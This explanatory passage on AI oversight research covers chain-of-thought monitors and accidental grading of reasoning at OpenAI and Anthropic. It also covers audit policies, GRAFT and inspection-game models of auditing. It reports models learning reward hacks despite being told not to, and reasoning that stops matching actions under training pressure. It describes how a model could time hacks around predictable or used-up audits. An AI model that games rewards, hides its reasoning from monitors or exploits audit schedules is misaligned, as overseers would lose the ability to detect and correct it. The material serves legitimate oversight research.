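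Monitors that read reasoning may face a similar problem. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about loopholes in a coding environment and asked them not to use the loopholes, but the models learned to hack anyway. In a run with a KL penalty, the reasoning stopped matching what the model did. In a run without the penalty, it still matched. The penalty may have kept the written reasoning close to its original, innocent style while the reward changed the behaviour. This explanation is tentative because there was only one run of each kind.

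### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies have accidentally run versions of Baker's experiment by giving some of the systems that set rewards access to the model's private reasoning. A grader could therefore have marked a rollout down for that reasoning.

At Anthropic, this error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. In a post on the incidents, Redwood says that 100 random samples would probably have exposed the larger error but not the smaller one. At a rate of 0.01%, an auditor would need about 30,000 random samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Redwood suggests concentrating some audits on the parts of training that most influence the final model, such as the last steps.

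It also proposes a test that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fault. The developer takes a finished rollout, changes only the reasoning, and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader can see the reasoning. The test is automatic, so a developer could run it in every environment before training begins.

OpenAI found cases of accidental chain-of-thought grading in its own models by building a scanner and running it over past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of rollouts. OpenAI concluded that the effect on monitoring was probably small, and asked outsiders to check its argument. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, and says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the incident would otherwise have caused.

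OpenAI relied on two findings. Showing the grader the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores it gave, and a general measure of how well monitors could detect misbehaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and saw no change in that measure.

The main reservation in the review is that the comparison could miss small effects. The grader that could read the reasoning agreed with the grader that couldn't about as often as two versions of the second grader, given different prompts, agreed with each other. If those two versions disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out that reading the reasoning changes 1% of scores.

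The review then describes a hypothetical model that mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and a grader that penalizes only those mentions. This is 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 rollouts per million. (The review's figure is ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) Training could still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, and the general measure wouldn't detect the change. A small fraction of a very large run can also be a large number of tokens. The review calculates that up to 1.5 billion tokens could have been affected, based on guesses that the run comprised ten trillion tokens and that the grader's access changed 1% of its scores.

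OpenAI responded with experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model had, and they didn't substantially change the properties tested. According to the review, this evidence is convincing for those properties, but rare admissions of bad intent might respond differently. Its estimate of the chance that the accident suppressed such admissions is around 3%.

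Preventing accidents of this kind wouldn't be enough to keep reasoning readable. According to the review, rewards for a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, which could pass on any habit of leaving things out. The review describes both as plausibly more important than the accident.

### Keeping monitor verdicts out of the reward

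Baker and colleagues conclude from their results that developers should use the model's reasoning only for monitoring and not put strong training pressure on it, even if this makes the model somewhat less capable. They call this loss of capability a monitorability tax.

Under such a policy, a flag triggers an investigation but does not lower that rollout's reward. If an audit confirms the hack, the developer repairs the environment and can pause the run or return to an earlier checkpoint. The repair removes the reward for exploiting that loophole, whether the hack is visible or hidden, so it gives hidden hacks no advantage over visible ones.

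Hacks that the monitor has found continue to be rewarded until the developer repairs the loophole. Suppose the monitor reveals that 5% of rollouts are hacks, and the odds of hacking grow by a factor of e^0.1 per step. Half of all rollouts will be hacks about 29 steps later, which takes less than half an hour in the LeetCode environment. If the developer can't repair the loophole in that time, they have to stop the run. Loopholes that affect a single problem are harder to handle, because each needs its own repair and there may be hundreds.

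The policy can still learn to hack when flagged rollouts are discarded, even though this looks gentler than a penalty, because training continues on whatever the monitor missed. Wong and colleagues found that discarding what a probe flagged prevented the shift in activations, but some models still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

The policy is meant for fallible monitors. Penalties from random, sound audits don't favour one kind of hack over another, since every hack has the same chance of losing its reward. The audit in the LeetCode experiments ran the real tests, so its verdicts could be used in the reward without making hacks harder for it to detect. When a task has no exact check, a developer has no such audit and has to choose between penalising hacks and being able to detect them.

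Ward and colleagues propose a way to use the monitor's verdicts without rewarding the model for hiding its reward hacking. Their method, GRAFT, adds a separate set of parameters to the model. When the monitor flags a rollout, the update changes only those parameters, which the developer deletes after training. The flagged rollout keeps its reward, so the model earns no extra reward by avoiding the flag.

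Hu and colleagues report that deleting the added parameters can also remove hacks that the monitor never flagged. The added parameters probably learn hacking in general, so training pushes the rest of the model less toward hacking. The reinforcement learning experiments used simple monitors and models of up to eight billion parameters. The model also keeps hacking throughout training, so the developer can't judge the result until the added parameters are deleted.

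### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied inspections in which the inspected party thinks ahead. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, published an early analysis in 1962 of how to verify arms control agreements with a limited number of inspections. *Inspection Games* (2002), by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, surveys the field, including applications to auditing and environmental control.

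This small game uses numbers from earlier calculations. An audit costs $5, and an unaudited hack does $100 of harm. An audit before the update prevents the harm. The model gets 3.5 for an undetected hack, −2.5 for a caught one and an average of 1.55 for honest work.

| | Developer audits | Developer doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model hacks | Model gets −2.5, developer loses $5 | Model gets 3.5, developer loses $100 |
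| Model works honestly | Model gets 1.55, developer loses $5 | Model gets 1.55, developer loses nothing |

If the developer always audits, the model does best to be honest, which makes the audits a waste of money. If the developer never audits, the model does best to hack. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Hacking and honesty earn the model the same average reward when the developer audits 32.5% of rollouts, the threshold worked out earlier for penalties. Auditing and not auditing cost the developer the same when the hack rate is 5/100, or 5%, which is Deming's threshold. The developer then loses an average of $5 per rollout. A heavier penalty lowers the audit rate in this equilibrium but not the hack rate. With −11.5 for a caught hack, the developer audits only 13% of rollouts, and the model still hacks on 5%.

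Suppose instead that the developer commits to auditing 33% of rollouts and tells the model. A hack then earns 1.52 on average, slightly less than honest work, so a model that maximizes expected reward never hacks. The developer's loss drops from $5 to $1.65 per rollout, or to about $0.65 with the heavier penalty.

The developer's commitment to audit the announced fraction of rollouts has to be credible, because once the model stops hacking, the developer could save money by skipping the audits. Software that draws the sample automatically can make the commitment credible. The developer must announce only the fraction, because if the model can predict which rollouts the software will select, it can hack on the other 67%.

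Dresher's inspection game spreads the inspections over time. In a two-stage training run, the developer has enough money for one thorough audit. The model can hack in one stage or not at all, and its behavior in the second stage can depend on whether the audit has already taken place. A caught hack scores +1 for the developer, an escaped hack −1 and no hack 0. If the developer always audits the first stage, the model hacks in the second, and the score is −1.

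The best plan is to audit the first stage with probability one third. If the model hacks immediately, the average score is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. If it waits, the average is also −1/3, because there is a one-third chance that the audit has been used up and the model can hack safely in the second stage. If the model couldn't tell whether the audit had happened, the developer could choose the stage by tossing a coin and average 0.

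Hiding past audits from the model helps when the number of audits is fixed. This is difficult in training, because the penalty from an audit reaches the model through the next update. Drawing every audit independently avoids the problem, because the audits never run out.

### How a trained model differs from a player

A player in these games compares averages exactly and switches completely when one option becomes slightly better, but training changes probabilities gradually, in response to rewards the model has actually received. At the announced 33%, hacking lowers the model's average reward by only 0.03, and random variation between batches would swamp that difference, so a developer who wants training to suppress hacking needs to audit well above the threshold. The experiments on penalties showed that the threshold also depends on how GRPO scales rewards within a group.

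Announcing audits changes what the model does only if the model takes the announcement into account, for instance when the prompt mentions audits. Otherwise, the model learns the audit rate only through penalties, and it learns nothing from them about a hack it hasn't yet tried. A penalty in one environment can also discourage hacking in environments that nobody audits, whereas a calculating player would have no reason to stop hacking there.

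Some evidence suggests that current models would find it hard to hide a plan on purpose, because they have little control over how they write their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported tests in which 13 reasoning models were told how to write their reasoning. They complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases, often failing even after noticing that they were failing. The concealment that Baker and colleagues saw is therefore more likely to have come from selection.

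This protection may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can each increase this control. Better base models can also do more without writing their reasoning down. The researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, but describe their two measures as imperfect.

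Training can also make a model more attentive to whatever sets its reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions did what the grader wanted more often. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) models mathematically why traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A model with that strategy would be more like the player in an inspection game than Qwen3-4B is.

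OpenAI has also described an internal model that, during reinforcement learning, sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models. In some examples it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it recognised that the behaviour could be reinforced and went ahead. It sometimes asked for a negative reward or for its output to be left out of training, so a model that reasons about training isn't always trying to protect its reward.
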